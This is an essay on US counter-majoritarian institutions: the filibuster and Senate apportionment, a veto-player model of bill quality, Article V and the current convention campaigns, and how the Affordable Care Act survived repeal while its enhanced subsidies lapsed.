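The filibuster often weakens majority rule more than equal representation of states does alone, but it can also let senators who represent most Americans stop a majority that doesn't. Evans found 570 votes between 1917 and 2022 in which most senators voting wanted to end debate but fell short of the required number. In 417 of them, the senators who blocked the measure also represented fewer people, so both rules worked against the larger population. In the other 153, or 27 percent, the blockers represented more people than the majority did.

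Since the early 1990s, whom the filibuster helps has largely depended on which party controls the Senate. Republicans from less populous states can block bills backed by senators who represent most of the country when Democrats are in control, while Democrats can use the same rule against a Republican majority that owes its seats partly to small states. During the 2022 debate on the Inflation Reduction Act, Democrats benefited from a 60-vote requirement even though they controlled the Senate. Three motions to waive budget rules won a majority of votes but fell short of 60, and the senators who supported them represented fewer people than those who opposed them.

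The Senate has partly tested what happens without the filibuster. In 2013 it let a simple majority end debate on most nominations, and in 2017 it extended this to Supreme Court nominations. Evans counted the later votes on nominees who had majority support but fewer than 60 votes. Under Democratic majorities, the senators in favor represented more people than those opposed in all 261 cases. Under the Republican majorities of 2017–20, they represented fewer people in 102 of 180 cases. Abolishing the filibuster while keeping two senators per state would therefore move the Senate closer to majority rule at some times and further from it at others.

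### The case for keeping equal votes

The simplest defense of equal votes in the Senate is that the large states promised them. McGowan agrees with Dahl that no principle justifies them, but thinks he overlooks what the compromise made possible. Without it, she argues, the thirteen states might have split into several countries, and Americans would have lost the benefits of a single large market. States are also political communities with their own laws and institutions, and many people still feel attached to them.

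This is a good reason for a delegate in 1787 to have voted for the compromise, but a weaker reason to keep equal votes now. Thirty-seven of the fifty states joined later, and Wyoming, for example, never threatened to find a foreign ally. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court also refused to let states copy the arrangement. It required both houses of a state legislature to represent people equally, and excused Congress because of the bargain that had created the union. Baker and Dinkin reply that "historical explanation is not contemporary justification". Still, residents of small states can fairly object to losing a right that their state has held since it joined, especially if they get nothing in return.

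Other defenders care less about the states than about slowing down majorities. Ellsworth told the convention that the few needed a check on the many to avoid being destroyed, and compared the Senate to the British House of Lords. Modern supporters of the filibuster add that extra hurdles encourage deliberation and force a party to seek votes from its opponents. A law with support from both parties may also be more likely to survive the next election. Most bills that pass do so by wide margins, which fits this argument, but this evidence excludes the bills that never passed.

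These arguments support a higher threshold for passing laws, but they don't explain why a voter in Wyoming should count more than one in Texas. Baker and Dinkin would distribute Senate seats by population and require a supermajority to pass a bill. That would still protect minorities from hasty change, wherever they lived. It would also make a hasty law hard to repeal once it had passed.

In *Senate Democracy*, law professor Eric Orts argues that Congress could give the larger states more senators by ordinary statute. Even if the courts accepted this, the bill would need votes from senators whose states would lose influence.

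### Vetoes that improve a bill

Hirsch and Shotts (2025), in *Veto Players and Policy Development*, offer a more precise version of the argument for broad coalitions. Most models of vetoes take the available policies as given and predict which can pass. Hirsch and Shotts let politicians put effort into writing better ones. A policy in their model has a position on a scale and a *quality*, which stands for things everyone values, such as lower costs or competent administration. Each player's payoff is the policy's quality minus the square of the distance between the policy's position and her ideal position.

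Two developers, one on each side, decide whether to write a bill and how good to make it. A centrist then chooses among the bills, and two veto players can reject the choice, in which case the existing policy stays.

Suppose the centrist is at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the developers are at 0 and 100, and the veto players are at 20 and 80. A developer must spend 3 units of effort to produce each unit of quality. The existing policy is at 25 and has no quality, so the centrist's payoff is −625. The developer at 100 is the most unhappy with this policy, but she needs the consent of the veto player at 20, and the policy is only 5 points from his ideal. Hirsch and Shotts's formulas put her best bill at about 47. That is 27 points from the veto player's ideal, so he needs about 686 units of quality to accept it.

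The centrist benefits from that quality too, and his payoff rises to 675. The developer at 0 doesn't write a competing bill, because he would lose more than he gained by beating this one. Without veto players, both developers would compete for the centrist's approval, but he would get only about 341 on average. The veto makes him better off because it forces the developer who writes the bill to make it better than competition would have.

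| Veto players | Existing policy | New policy | Centrist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Varies, as both sides compete | 341 on average |
| 20 and 80 | 25 | 47 | 675 |
| 20 and 80 | 40 | 47 | 300 |
| 5 and 95 | 25 | 37 | 425 |
| 5 and 95 | 40 | None | −100 |

In the last row, the veto players are so extreme that neither developer finds a new policy worth what it would take to satisfy them. Nobody writes a bill, so the existing policy survives. The third row shows that less extreme veto players can also hurt the centrist when the existing policy is fairly close to him, since the developer then has less reason to work hard. Very moderate veto players hurt him as well, because they weaken the competition between the two sides without demanding much.

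In the Senate, Hirsch and Shotts treat the 41st and 60th most liberal members as the veto players, because a bill usually needs one of them to reach 60 votes. Since the 1970s, the ideological gap between these two senators has grown faster than the gap between the typical Democrat and the typical Republican. Over the same period, the Senate went from both parties drafting serious bills, to the majority drafting and the minority obstructing, and then to frequent gridlock. Their model predicts this sequence, although growing hostility between the parties could produce much of it even if the incentive to write good bills stayed the same.

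It also suggests why moderate senators have defended a rule that seems to limit their power. In 2022, the Democrats Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema helped defeat a filibuster exception for a voting-rights bill, 52 to 48. Hirsch and Shotts expect moderates to turn against the filibuster if the parties keep moving apart, because the rule will then bring them fewer good bills and more gridlock.

Their centrist is the median senator, and they don't claim that what helps him also helps the country. Because every state has two senators regardless of population, his views may be some distance from the median American's. A filibuster that produces bills he prefers could still leave most voters with policies they like less.

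## Amending the US Constitution under Article V, and the call for a new convention

Eric Orts argues that Congress can give large states more senators by ordinary law. If he is wrong, that change would take a constitutional amendment. Article V, which sets out the amendment process, allows states with less than 5 percent of the country's population to block any amendment. Sanford Levinson thinks this traps Americans in a badly designed system of government, and he wants a new constitutional convention. Defenders of Article V answer that a high threshold produces better constitutional rules. The framers faced an even stricter amendment rule in 1787 and ignored it.

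### How thirteen states can stop an amendment

Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote of each house, or the legislatures of two-thirds of the states can apply for a convention to propose one. All 27 amendments began in Congress. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify any proposal, and Congress chooses whether state legislatures or state conventions will vote on it. According to Magliocca's *Article V Constitutional Conventions*, Congress has chosen state conventions only once, for the repeal of Prohibition in 1933.

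| Step | Needed to proceed | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Congress proposes, with every member voting | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives |
| States apply for a convention | 34 legislatures | 17 legislatures that don't apply |
| States ratify | 38 states | 13 states |

The states have 99 legislative chambers, two in every state except Nebraska, which has one. When legislatures ratify, thirteen chambers in different states can defeat an amendment that the other 86 support. In the 2020 census, the thirteen least populous states had 14.6 million people, or 4.4 percent of the population of the fifty states. The twelve most populous states, with almost 60 percent, are one short of the thirteen needed to block an amendment.

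Those thirteen small states are no more likely to act as a bloc here than in the Senate. Opponents from states of many sizes stopped the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex. Congress proposed it in 1972 by overwhelming majorities, and Hawaii ratified it within an hour. In Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution*, Levinson recounts how the activist Phyllis Schlafly then organized a campaign that held it to 35 of the 38 states it needed. A rule requiring a three-fifths vote in the Illinois legislature helped her. Three more states ratified the amendment decades later, after Congress's deadline had passed.

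Article V gives one rule extra protection: "no State, without its Consent, shall be deprived of its equal Suffrage in the ..." On a literal reading, Wyoming could keep an equal vote even if the other 49 states ratified an amendment to take it away. The convention of 1787 adopted equal votes by a margin of one. Making a rule harder to change than it was to adopt is called *entrenchment*, and this is an extreme case. *Democracy*, a chapter from a book that proposes abolishing state governments, concludes that a literal reading would put the rule beyond amendment forever. Thirty-eight states might be able to repeal the clause first and redistribute the seats afterward, but nobody has tried.

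### Levinson's eight defects

Levinson set out his complaints in *Our Undemocratic Constitution* (2006) and condensed them in a Drake Law Review article, *How the United States Constitution Contributes to the Democratic Deficit in America* (2007). He first objects to equal state votes in the Senate. The Electoral College can give the presidency to someone who came second in the popular vote. Congress can remove a president for crimes but not for incompetence, and a president who loses an election keeps full power for another ten weeks. Supreme Court justices can serve for up to four decades. If an attack killed or disabled much of Congress, the country would have no quick way to replace the members.

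Levinson also objects that presidents can veto a bill simply because they dislike it. By 2007, they had used the veto more than 2,500 times, while the Supreme Court had struck down about 165 federal laws. He complains that law professors obsess over the Court and teach students almost nothing about the much more important veto.

The last of the eight defects is Article V itself, because correcting most of the others would take an amendment. Levinson thought it extremely unlikely that the fourteen smallest states would accept changes to the Senate or the Electoral College, since both favor them. But hardly anyone benefits from a Congress that can't refill its seats after an attack. Levinson (2020), in *Article V After 230 Years*, gives a reason that also covers such cases. The odds against any amendment are so long that most rational people spend their time, money and energy on something else.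 A high threshold can therefore preserve a rule that hardly anyone wants by discouraging reformers from trying. Such rules are sometimes changed anyway, as when an amendment ratified in 1933 moved presidential inaugurations from March to January.

Unlike the US Constitution, New York's requires voters to decide every twenty years whether to hold a convention to revise it. Thirteen other states have similar provisions. Levinson says he would vote for a convention if the US Constitution had such a provision.

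Sanford Levinson admits that 34 states are unlikely to apply for a convention with power over the whole Constitution. He hopes instead for a popular movement strong enough to make Congress call one without their applications. He adds that the delegates should then ignore the clause that protects each state's equal vote in the Senate. Law & Liberty's *Sanford Levinson's New Constitutional Settlement* describes a later version of his plan, in which randomly chosen citizens would draft the changes and a national referendum would approve them. By 2024, in University of Texas School of Law's *Constitutional Convention 2.0*, he was calling the Constitution "a clear and present danger to our national survival". He reports that most of his friends and colleagues accept much of his diagnosis, but that the idea of a convention horrifies them.

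### The case for a high threshold

Michael Rappaport, who also favors supermajority votes on government spending, and his fellow law professor John McGinnis defend high thresholds for constitutional rules in *A pragmatic defense of originalism* (2007). They point out that a bad constitutional rule does lasting harm because it is so hard to repeal, and they think bare majorities would adopt many bad ones. One party might rush to write low taxes into the Constitution before its rival could write in welfare benefits, even if both thought the country would be better off with neither provision. People also tend to assume that present trends will continue, which is dangerous when they are making rules for the distant future. Citizens who have to live for decades under rules they hate may lose loyalty to the whole system.

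If an amendment needs far more than half the votes, a party usually has to win over some of its opponents, which makes all these mistakes less likely. McGinnis and Rappaport, like Buchanan, trust wide agreement more than a majority vote, though they don't ask for unanimity. They also use the argument to defend *originalism*, the view that judges should give a constitutional provision the meaning it had when people ratified it. They argue that a supermajority approved that meaning, but not the ones judges have found since.

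Women and nearly all African Americans had no say in adopting the Constitution, so no supermajority of the population approved it. This is an obvious problem for McGinnis and Rappaport's argument, and they admit it. They respond that later amendments gave both groups the vote, and that there is no strong case that the Constitution would have been systematically different if those groups had taken part.

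David Law and David McGowan (2007), in *There Is Nothing Pragmatic About Originalism*, reply that nobody asked newly enfranchised Americans to ratify the Constitution retroactively. They doubt that Black Americans would have approved a clause requiring the return of people who escaped from slavery, or one that protected the slave trade until 1808. Without such clauses, the southern states might not have joined. Law and McGowan also ask why anyone should bother to hold the vote if scholars can work out by thought experiment what a supermajority would have accepted.

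Even among the men who could vote, support was often narrow. Massachusetts ratified by 187 votes to 168 and New York by 30 to 27. Law and McGowan calculated that if the same formula had applied in 2007, states with less than a third of the country's voters could have adopted a constitution. Since a bare majority in each state would have been enough, supporters might have made up less than 17 percent of the electorate.

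They also deny that wide agreement proves a rule does more good than harm, because the minority may lose far more than the majority gains. If three-quarters of a population is free and one-quarter is enslaved, slavery could win a supermajority vote.

McGinnis and Rappaport give good reasons to be wary of new constitutional rules, but those reasons are weaker support for keeping old ones. A party that wants its tax policy in the Constitution should have to persuade some of the people who disagree. But states have equal votes in the Senate because the small states insisted on it when the Constitution was written, and nobody has had to win a supermajority to keep that rule since.

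### Is the rule to blame for the lack of amendments?

The political scientist Donald Lutz scored national constitutions on the difficulty of their amendment procedures. Levinson reports that the United States scored 5.10, second only to Yugoslavia, and moved to first when Yugoslavia broke up. Lutz found that countries with harder procedures tended to amend their constitutions less often, as did those with shorter constitutions.

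Tom Ginsburg and James Melton disputed this in a 2015 article. They found that the formal rules were a poor predictor of how often a country amended its constitution, and that its past rate of amendment was a better one. They attributed this to "amendment culture", or shared attitudes about whether amending a constitution is normal.

American history gives some support to the view that habit, as well as the amendment rule, explains why amendments are rare. In *Bring on a New Constitutional Convention*, Levinson notes that the country adopted four important amendments in the eight years after Woodrow Wilson's election in 1912. No amendment that Congress has proposed since 1971 has succeeded. The thresholds were the same in both periods, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. But the effects of habit and difficulty are hard to separate. If people stop proposing amendments because they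 expect to lose, as Levinson says they do, a hard procedure will in time produce a culture in which nobody tries. The same threshold also becomes harder to reach when the parties move apart, since neither usually controls 38 states.

### Changing the Constitution without amending it

Americans have changed what their Constitution means much more often than they have changed its text. The Supreme Court allowed minimum-wage laws in 1937 without an amendment. During the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment, the Court began striking down laws that treated men and women differently, which made it harder to argue that the amendment would change the law much.

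McGinnis and Rappaport regret this way of making changes. They believe President Roosevelt's supporters could probably have passed an amendment to authorize the New Deal. In his reply for Law & Liberty, Levinson points out that the Democrats fully controlled only 34 of the 48 state legislatures, two short of the 36 needed to ratify. In the middle of the Depression, they would also have had to agree on a text and wait for every legislature to meet, and the Texas legislature met only every two years.

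Levinson adds that presidents and Congress have probably changed the constitutional order more than judges have. President Truman, for instance, took the country into the Korean War on his own authority. But Levinson agrees with McGinnis and Rappaport that Americans have lost a great deal by giving up on formal amendments. People are more likely to accept a new text adopted through Article V than a ruling by a few elite lawyers, and the debate over one amendment might have encouraged them to consider others.

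Reinterpretation also has limits. Judges can argue about what "due process" or "liberty" requires, but they can't read "two Senators from each State" to mean ten for California. Levinson thinks the Constitution's main problems lie in its structure rather than its protection of rights, and courts can help least with structure. The Senate and the Electoral College also help determine who becomes a judge.

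### The escape from unanimity in 1787

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could not levy taxes, and changing that required the consent of every state. In 1781 it asked the states to let it collect a 5 percent duty on imports to pay its war debts, but Rhode Island refused. A revised plan failed in 1786 because New York, which collected its own duties at its busy port, would not accept the terms. Magliocca writes that none of the many improvements Congress proposed to the Articles won every state's approval.

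In 1787, Congress endorsed a convention in Philadelphia "for the sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles. The delegates wrote a new constitution instead. It would take effect once conventions in nine states ratified it, and would bind only the states that ratified it. James Madison defended this rule in *The Federalist* No. 40. He thought it absurd that a majority in Rhode Island, which had about a sixtieth of the country's people, could stop everyone else.

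Under the Articles, one state's refusal kept all thirteen under the old system. The new procedure let the others go ahead, leaving that state outside the union. Only eleven states had joined when George Washington took office in April 1789. North Carolina ratified that November and Rhode Island the following year, after the other states had threatened it.

New York's decision shows how much pressure this put on reluctant states. Alexander Hamilton estimated that four-sevenths of New Yorkers and two-thirds of the delegates to the state's ratifying convention opposed the Constitution in principle. According to Law and McGowan, the convention approved it anyway because many delegates feared that the area around New York City would break away from the state if they refused.

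Scholars still disagree about whether any of this was legal. In *The Convention Method for Proposing Amendments*, Rappaport argues that the Philadelphia convention could give any advice it liked because it had no official power, but that Congress broke the law when it sent the states a plan that did not require unanimity. The legal scholar Akhil Amar has argued that the Articles were a treaty, which the states could abandon because some of them had already violated it. Rappaport answers that the present Constitution is not a treaty, so this reasoning would not help anyone trying to get around Article V.

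The framers held later reformers to a higher threshold than the one they had set for ratifying the Constitution. Ratification required nine of thirteen states, or about 69 percent, while Article V requires 75 percent. Magliocca suspects that the framers gave the matter little thought at the end of a long convention. Rappaport has a better explanation, which is that nine was exactly three-quarters of the twelve states that took part in the convention, since Rhode Island had boycotted it.

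Levinson wants a new convention to bypass the clause guaranteeing states equal Senate votes, as the 1787 convention bypassed the unanimity rule under the Articles of Confederation. Most of the circumstances that made this work in 1787 are missing today. The old Congress couldn't pay its debts, so even states that valued their veto had reasons to want a stronger government. A small state now has a working national government and extra votes in it, and it can keep both by refusing to change. To get its consent, the other states would have to make a credible threat to go on without it.

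### Where the convention campaigns stand

The framers added the convention route because they expected Congress to resist limits on its own power. When an early draft allowed amendments only with Congress's consent, George Mason objected that Congress might abuse its power and, for that very reason, refuse consent. But the states have never used the convention route, so in practice Congress has a veto over every amendment. Rappaport thinks this may have prevented several popular reforms, including a balanced-budget requirement and term limits for members of Congress.

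The best-organized current campaign is the conservative-led Convention of States. It seeks amendments that would restrain federal spending, limit federal power and set term limits for federal officials. In early 2026, Kansas became the twentieth state to pass the campaign's resolution, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Convention of States hits 20. Here's what happens at 34*, so the campaign needs fourteen more. The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution 51* (2026), a similar resolution, went to a House committee in February.

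In Kansas, the campaign first faced a veto in the state's own constitution, which since 1974 had required two-thirds of the members of each house to approve any application for a convention. Two Republican state senators challenged the requirement, and US District Judge Toby Crouse ruled in their favor (Sunflower State Journal's *Judge rules against supermajority requirement for convention of states*). The House later approved a separate application on congressional term limits by 80 votes to 42 (Sunflower State Journal's *Convention of states bill clears Legislature following key court ruling*). The old rule would have required 84 votes in the 125-member House.

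Some supporters of a balanced budget say the states passed the two-thirds mark long ago. The economist Steve Hanke and David Walker (2026) claim in *It is time for a state to take Congress to court* that 39 states had active applications in 1979, so Congress had to call a convention. They want a state attorney general to sue. But only 30 of those applications were about fiscal policy, and the other nine asked for a convention on any subject. Magliocca also counts 30 for a balanced budget and does not think the states reached the threshold. From 1993 to 2011, twelve legislatures tried to withdraw all their past applications, but it is unclear whether a state can do this.

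Magliocca points out that if applications on every subject counted together, Congress should have called a convention decades ago. The Supreme Court has never decided who settles disputes over how to count them. For now Congress counts the applications, although a convention would bypass Congress in proposing amendments.

State applications for a convention can influence Congress even when fewer than two-thirds of the states apply. Madison proposed the Bill of Rights partly to head off a second convention, which New York and Virginia had requested. By one count, 31 states had asked for a convention on the direct election of senators by 1912, one short of the 32 needed. The Senate then dropped its resistance, though it may have been responding to public opinion rather than to the applications. Rappaport doubts that the threat still works, because Congress can see that many state legislators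 are afraid of a convention themselves.

### Could a convention ignore its instructions?

Legislators' main fear is a "runaway" convention, one that meets to discuss the budget, for example, and goes on to rewrite the rest of the Constitution. The John Birch Society, on the far right, and Common Cause, a liberal watchdog group, both oppose a convention for this reason. *Nothing to Fear but Article V Itself* (Wolverton, 2026) reports that Convention of States Action, which runs the campaign for a convention, has accused the Birch Society of "dangerous pessimism". Liberal law professors have a similar quarrel. *A New, and Old, Approach to Constitutional Conventions* (Pozen, 2023) says that a long disagreement among contributors to the blog Balkinization, with Levinson on one side, has reached an impasse.

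Rappaport argues that Article V permits limited conventions. Its text provides for a "convention for proposing amendments", and a meeting to consider one particular amendment fits that description. Georgia's constitution of 1777 expressly provided for limited conventions, so the idea was familiar. He says that if delegates went beyond their instructions, their proposals would be void. Magliocca gives the opposing argument that the Philadelphia convention is a precedent for a convention free to propose anything, perhaps even an easier way to ratify its proposals.

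Hanke and Walker expect the states to keep a convention to its subject, because most of them have applied only for a fiscal amendment. Even if the delegates ignored their instructions, 38 states would normally have to ratify the result, so 13 could block it. This is a strong safeguard unless the convention lowers the number of states required, as the 1787 convention did. Rappaport thinks a runaway convention would be illegal but still considers the fear of one rational. The Supreme Court or Congress might hesitate to reject an amendment that had clear public support.

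Senator Sam Ervin tried to settle some of these questions in advance. His bill would have let states withdraw their applications and made delegates swear to stay on the subject and not change the ratification rule. The Senate passed it in the early 1970s, but the House did not. No such law exists, so legislators who apply for a convention still have to guess what it might do.

Rappaport would replace the convention with a procedure in which two-thirds of the state legislatures propose an amendment by agreeing on its exact words. A supermajority of voters in a national referendum would then ratify it. Adopting this procedure would take an amendment, so either Congress would have to propose an amendment that ends its own veto or the states would have to risk a convention.

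## The failed repeal of the Affordable Care Act and the durability of welfare programs

Vetoes can protect a reform as well as prevent one. For most of the twentieth century, opponents of national health insurance in the United States had to win at only one stage of lawmaking. After the Affordable Care Act (ACA) became law in 2010, its opponents had to win at every stage, and in 2017 they fell one vote short in the Senate. The extra insurance subsidies that Congress added in 2021 lacked this protection because they had an expiry date. They ended even though a majority in each chamber voted to extend them.

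### How the vetoes changed sides

President Harry Truman asked Congress for national health insurance in 1945, and Bill Clinton tried to guarantee coverage for everyone in 1993, but neither got a bill passed. The political scientist Paul Pierson notes in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that clear majorities of Americans often favored some form of national health insurance, even when Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency. Determined opponents could still stop it because American lawmaking gave them many chances to do so.

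Democrats got the ACA through the Senate without a single Republican vote because they briefly held 60 seats, exactly enough to end a filibuster. The law gave states federal money to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to more adults. It subsidized private insurance for people who buy their own on new Marketplaces and barred insurers from turning away anyone who was already ill. It also required most people to have insurance or pay a penalty, a rule called the individual mandate.

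Undoing any of this took another law, which the House, the Senate and the president had to approve. In Barack Obama's second term, a Republican Congress passed a bill to repeal much of the ACA, and he vetoed it. By the time a Republican president took office in 2017, millions of people had insurance they could lose if the ACA was repealed.

### One vote short in 2017

Republicans now controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, but they had only 52 senators, too few to end a filibuster. They therefore used *budget reconciliation*, a procedure that limits debate on certain budget bills so that a simple majority can pass them. Each provision in a reconciliation bill had to change federal spending or revenue in more than an incidental way. The bill could cut Medicaid or abolish the penalty for going without insurance, but it couldn't easily replace the ACA's rules for insurers with a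 different system.

The House passed its bill on May 4 by 217 votes to 213. PBS reported that the vote came before the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress nonpartisan estimates of what bills would do, had analyzed the final version. Three weeks later, the CBO's *H.R. 1628, American Health Care Act of 2017* (2017) projected that the bill would reduce federal deficits by $119 billion over ten years. Compared with existing law, 14 million more people would be uninsured in 2018 and 23 million more in 2026, according to HPM Matters' *CBO Report with Cost Estimates for H.R. 1628* (2017). That would leave 51 million people under 65 uninsured in 2026, instead of 28 million. Medicaid would lose $834 billion in federal money over the decade, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New CBO Estimates*.

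On July 25, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to begin debate, with Vice President Mike Pence breaking the tie. Republican leaders then tried three versions of the repeal bill in four days.

The first was the Senate's own replacement bill, with two additions. Ted Cruz wanted to let insurers sell cheaper plans with less coverage, and Rob Portman wanted another $100 billion for Medicaid. With these additions, the bill needed 60 votes to waive the budget rules, according to Countable's *The Latest*. It got 43, with nine Republicans voting against it.

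The next day, the Senate rejected, 45 to 55, a bill to repeal much of the ACA after a two-year delay that would leave time to write a replacement. According to Ballotpedia's *Republican effort to repeal the ACA, July 2017*, the bill closely resembled the one Obama had vetoed. Six of the seven Republicans who opposed it had voted for the earlier bill, when supporting repeal was safe because Obama would veto it.

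The last version, known as the "skinny" repeal, was eight pages long, and Republican leaders released it a few hours before the vote. It would have ended the individual mandate, suspended the employer mandate for eight years, and repealed a tax on medical devices, among other changes, according to a summary by the National Association of Realtors. The AFL-CIO's *Amendment to Eliminate the Individual Mandate of the Affordable Care Act* (2017) said the bill would have left about 16 million more people uninsured. Leaders hoped to use it to open negotiations with the House on a larger bill. It failed by 49 votes to 51 in the early hours of July 28, with Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain joining all the Democrats in opposition. One more vote in favor would have created a tie for Pence to break.

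None of the three bills won even 50 votes, so the filibuster did not defeat them directly. The House had already passed a repeal, and the ACA survived because a second chamber had to agree. If the House could have legislated alone, its bill might have become law in May, though some members might have voted differently if their vote had been final. The filibuster did have an indirect effect, because it pushed Republicans into a procedure that let them take away money and coverage but made it hard to offer a full replacement.

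Supporters of repeal later achieved part of their goal. In December 2017, Congress reduced the individual mandate's penalty to zero as part of a tax law, which was much easier than ending a benefit.

### Why cutting a program is harder than creating one

Pierson had tried to explain this difference more than twenty years earlier. He studied Margaret Thatcher in Britain and Ronald Reagan in the United States, who both came to office determined to shrink the welfare state. He argued that politicians who expand a program try to claim credit, while those who cut one mostly try to avoid blame.

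Welfare programs are hard to cut partly because a cut hurts a particular group, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else. Dairy farmers who live on a subsidy have a strong reason to organize, but shoppers who pay a few cents more for milk do not. People also react more strongly to losing something than to gaining something of equal value. Pierson cites psychological experiments in which people took greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and election studies in which dislike of a candidate affected voters' behavior more than approval did.

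Programs also create organizations that defend them. The American Association of Retired Persons, founded in 1958, had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300 by the late 1980s. Labor unions had helped build many welfare programs, but these newer groups could protect the programs even as unions declined. Pierson called this kind of effect *policy feedback*, meaning that an earlier policy changes the politics of later ones.

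He thought cuts were still possible. A government can hide them, for example by delaying their effect for years. It can cut benefits for only some of a program's users, or compensate the people most likely to protest. Each method has a drawback. Compensation uses up the money the cut was supposed to save, and a delayed cut gives a later government time to reverse it.

Reagan's attempt to reduce disability benefits shows what happened when a government did none of these things. In 1980, Congress told officials to check whether people on the disability rolls still qualified, and expected to save $10 million over four years. The new administration started early, reviewed many more people than planned, and found nearly half of them ineligible. By 1984, almost 500,000 people had lost their benefits, though more than 200,000 won them back. Some people who lost their benefits killed themselves.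 Twenty-eight states stopped carrying out the reviews, either by choice or because a court ordered them to.

Inaction favored Reagan here, because the reviews would continue unless Congress passed a law to restrain them. Republicans also controlled the Senate. Congress still passed such a law, by 410 to 1 in the House and 96 to 0 in the Senate. The beneficiaries did not need a veto, because hardly anyone in Congress was willing to side against them.

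Spending figures also suggest that the two governments changed less than they had hoped. Between 1978 and 1990, social spending fell from 24.1 to 23.0 percent of the economy in Britain, while federal social spending in the United States rose from 11.2 to 11.3 percent. After inflation, this spending grew by 22 percent in Britain and 35 percent in the United States.

The paper *Was Pierson right?* objects that he drew his conclusions from what happened under the two governments, without estimating what would have happened under others. If unemployment rises, for instance, a government has to spend more on benefits unless it cuts what each person gets, so total spending may hold steady even as individual benefits shrink. Pierson partly guarded against this by examining the rules of individual programs as well as their budgets. He also acknowledged that inequality had risen sharply in both countries,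 partly because of government policy.

Reagan's most lasting success was on taxes. In the 1970s, inflation pushed people into higher tax brackets, so revenue rose without a vote. A 1981 law tied the brackets to prices, so politicians who wanted that revenue had to vote for a tax increase. Pierson thought this and other tax changes would restrict American social programs for the foreseeable future.

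### Why the National Health Service survived without a veto

Britain is a test of how much vetoes matter. Thatcher had a solid majority in Parliament throughout her time in office, and no president, separately elected chamber or constitutional court could stop her. If vetoes were the main reason welfare programs last, Britain's should have shrunk far more than America's. Pierson rated how far each government succeeded in cutting welfare in five areas.

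| Area | Thatcher's success | Reagan's success |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions | High | Low |
| Housing | High | High |
| Income support | Low | Low |
| Health care | Low | Low to moderate |
| Disability and sickness | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |

Only pensions clearly fit the prediction. Thatcher left people near retirement alone and encouraged younger ones to take out private pensions, so few voters saw an immediate loss. She also sold public housing to its tenants, and the resulting shortage of public housing became a problem only later.

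Thatcher had no such opportunity in health care. The National Health Service treated everyone at little or no charge, so patients would notice any decline immediately. Her government considered compulsory private insurance in the early 1980s and again in 1988, and rejected it both times. She assured voters that the service was "safe with us". Pierson thinks this was partly because a strong government concentrates blame as well as power. British voters knew who was responsible, whereas American politicians could often blame each other.

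Cost was an obstacle, as well as public opinion. Private insurance premiums rose by 61 percent between 1981 and 1983, while retail prices rose by 14 percent. A government that wanted to spend less had reason to keep a public system that controlled costs better.

Ten rough ratings from two countries can't settle the question, but they suggest that popular programs often survive because politicians fear voters, even where nobody holds a veto. Vetoes matter more when a party is willing to risk angering voters. In 2017, the House passed a repeal bill with 217 votes despite that risk. Fear of voters may have helped persuade three senators to vote against repeal, but their votes were decisive only because the Senate had to agree and the parties were so evenly matched.

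### When Congress did cut benefits

The protection sometimes fails. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 limited what patients could owe for hospital and doctors' bills under Medicare, the public insurance program for people over 65, and added coverage for prescription drugs. Enrollees had to pay for the new benefits themselves. The better-off owed a surcharge of up to $800 in the first year, and many of them already had similar coverage through former employers. They protested furiously, and in 1989 the House voted 360 to 66 for repeal. By the end of the year, Congress had repealed most of the law.

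Here the people the program was supposed to help felt they were losing. The surcharge arrived before most of the benefits did, so loss aversion worked against the program. The House, the Senate and the president could each have refused to repeal it, but none of them wanted to, so their veto power did not protect it.

The budget law of July 2025 is a harder case for Pierson, because it cut Medicaid while tens of millions of people depended on it. Republicans used reconciliation, as they had in 2017, and again lost three of their own senators. But they now held 53 seats instead of 52, and the extra seat gave them 50 votes instead of 49, which allowed Vice President JD Vance to break the tie and pass the bill.

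The CBO projects that the 2025 law, the expired ACA subsidies and new Marketplace rules will together leave about 15 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Health Coverage Tracker*. KFF, a nonpartisan health-policy organization, gives an estimate of 14 million for the law and the subsidies alone in its *Policy Research*.

The law's design follows some of Pierson's advice for avoiding blame. Its best-known Medicaid provision requires many adults to show that they are working, studying or volunteering, and exempts others, such as people with serious medical conditions. Most states did not have to enforce it until January 2027, two months after the midterm elections. People may lose coverage because they missed a paperwork deadline, which makes the loss harder to trace to a vote in Congress.

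### Subsidies with an expiry date

In both the repeal fight and the Medicaid fight, the people who wanted cuts had to pass a law. For some programs, the people who want to keep benefits flowing have to pass one instead. Pierson describes how Congress used to extend unemployment benefits in each recession by passing a new law. To shrink that help, Reagan only had to keep Congress from passing another extension.

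Congress made the ACA's enhanced subsidies temporary. The original act gave no subsidies to people who earned more than four times the official poverty line. In 2021, Congress increased the subsidies for people below that limit and capped what people above it had to pay for a standard plan at 8.5 percent of their income. A 2022 law extended both changes through 2025. Democrats passed both laws through reconciliation. A temporary benefit has a smaller official cost than a permanent one, and its supporters could hope that a later Congress would not dare to let it lapse.

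As the deadline approached, Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, but a bill to fund federal agencies still needed 60 votes in the Senate. Most Democrats refused to vote for one unless Republicans renewed the subsidies. Agencies shut down on October 1, 2025, and stayed shut for 43 days, the longest closure in American history. A group of Senate Democrats then agreed to end it in return for a vote on the subsidies, as News From The States reported.

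Republicans had promised to hold a vote on the subsidies, but not to support them. On December 11, a bill to extend the subsidies for three years received 51 votes to 48, short of the 60 it needed. Four Republicans voted for it, and Axios' *Senate rejects rival Obamacare bills* (2025) notes that 13 would have been enough. A Republican alternative that would have put money into health savings accounts failed by the same margin. In a KFF poll that autumn, cited in Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects Obamacare Credit Renewal, Teeing Up Premium Spike*, three-quarters of Americans wanted to keep the subsidies.

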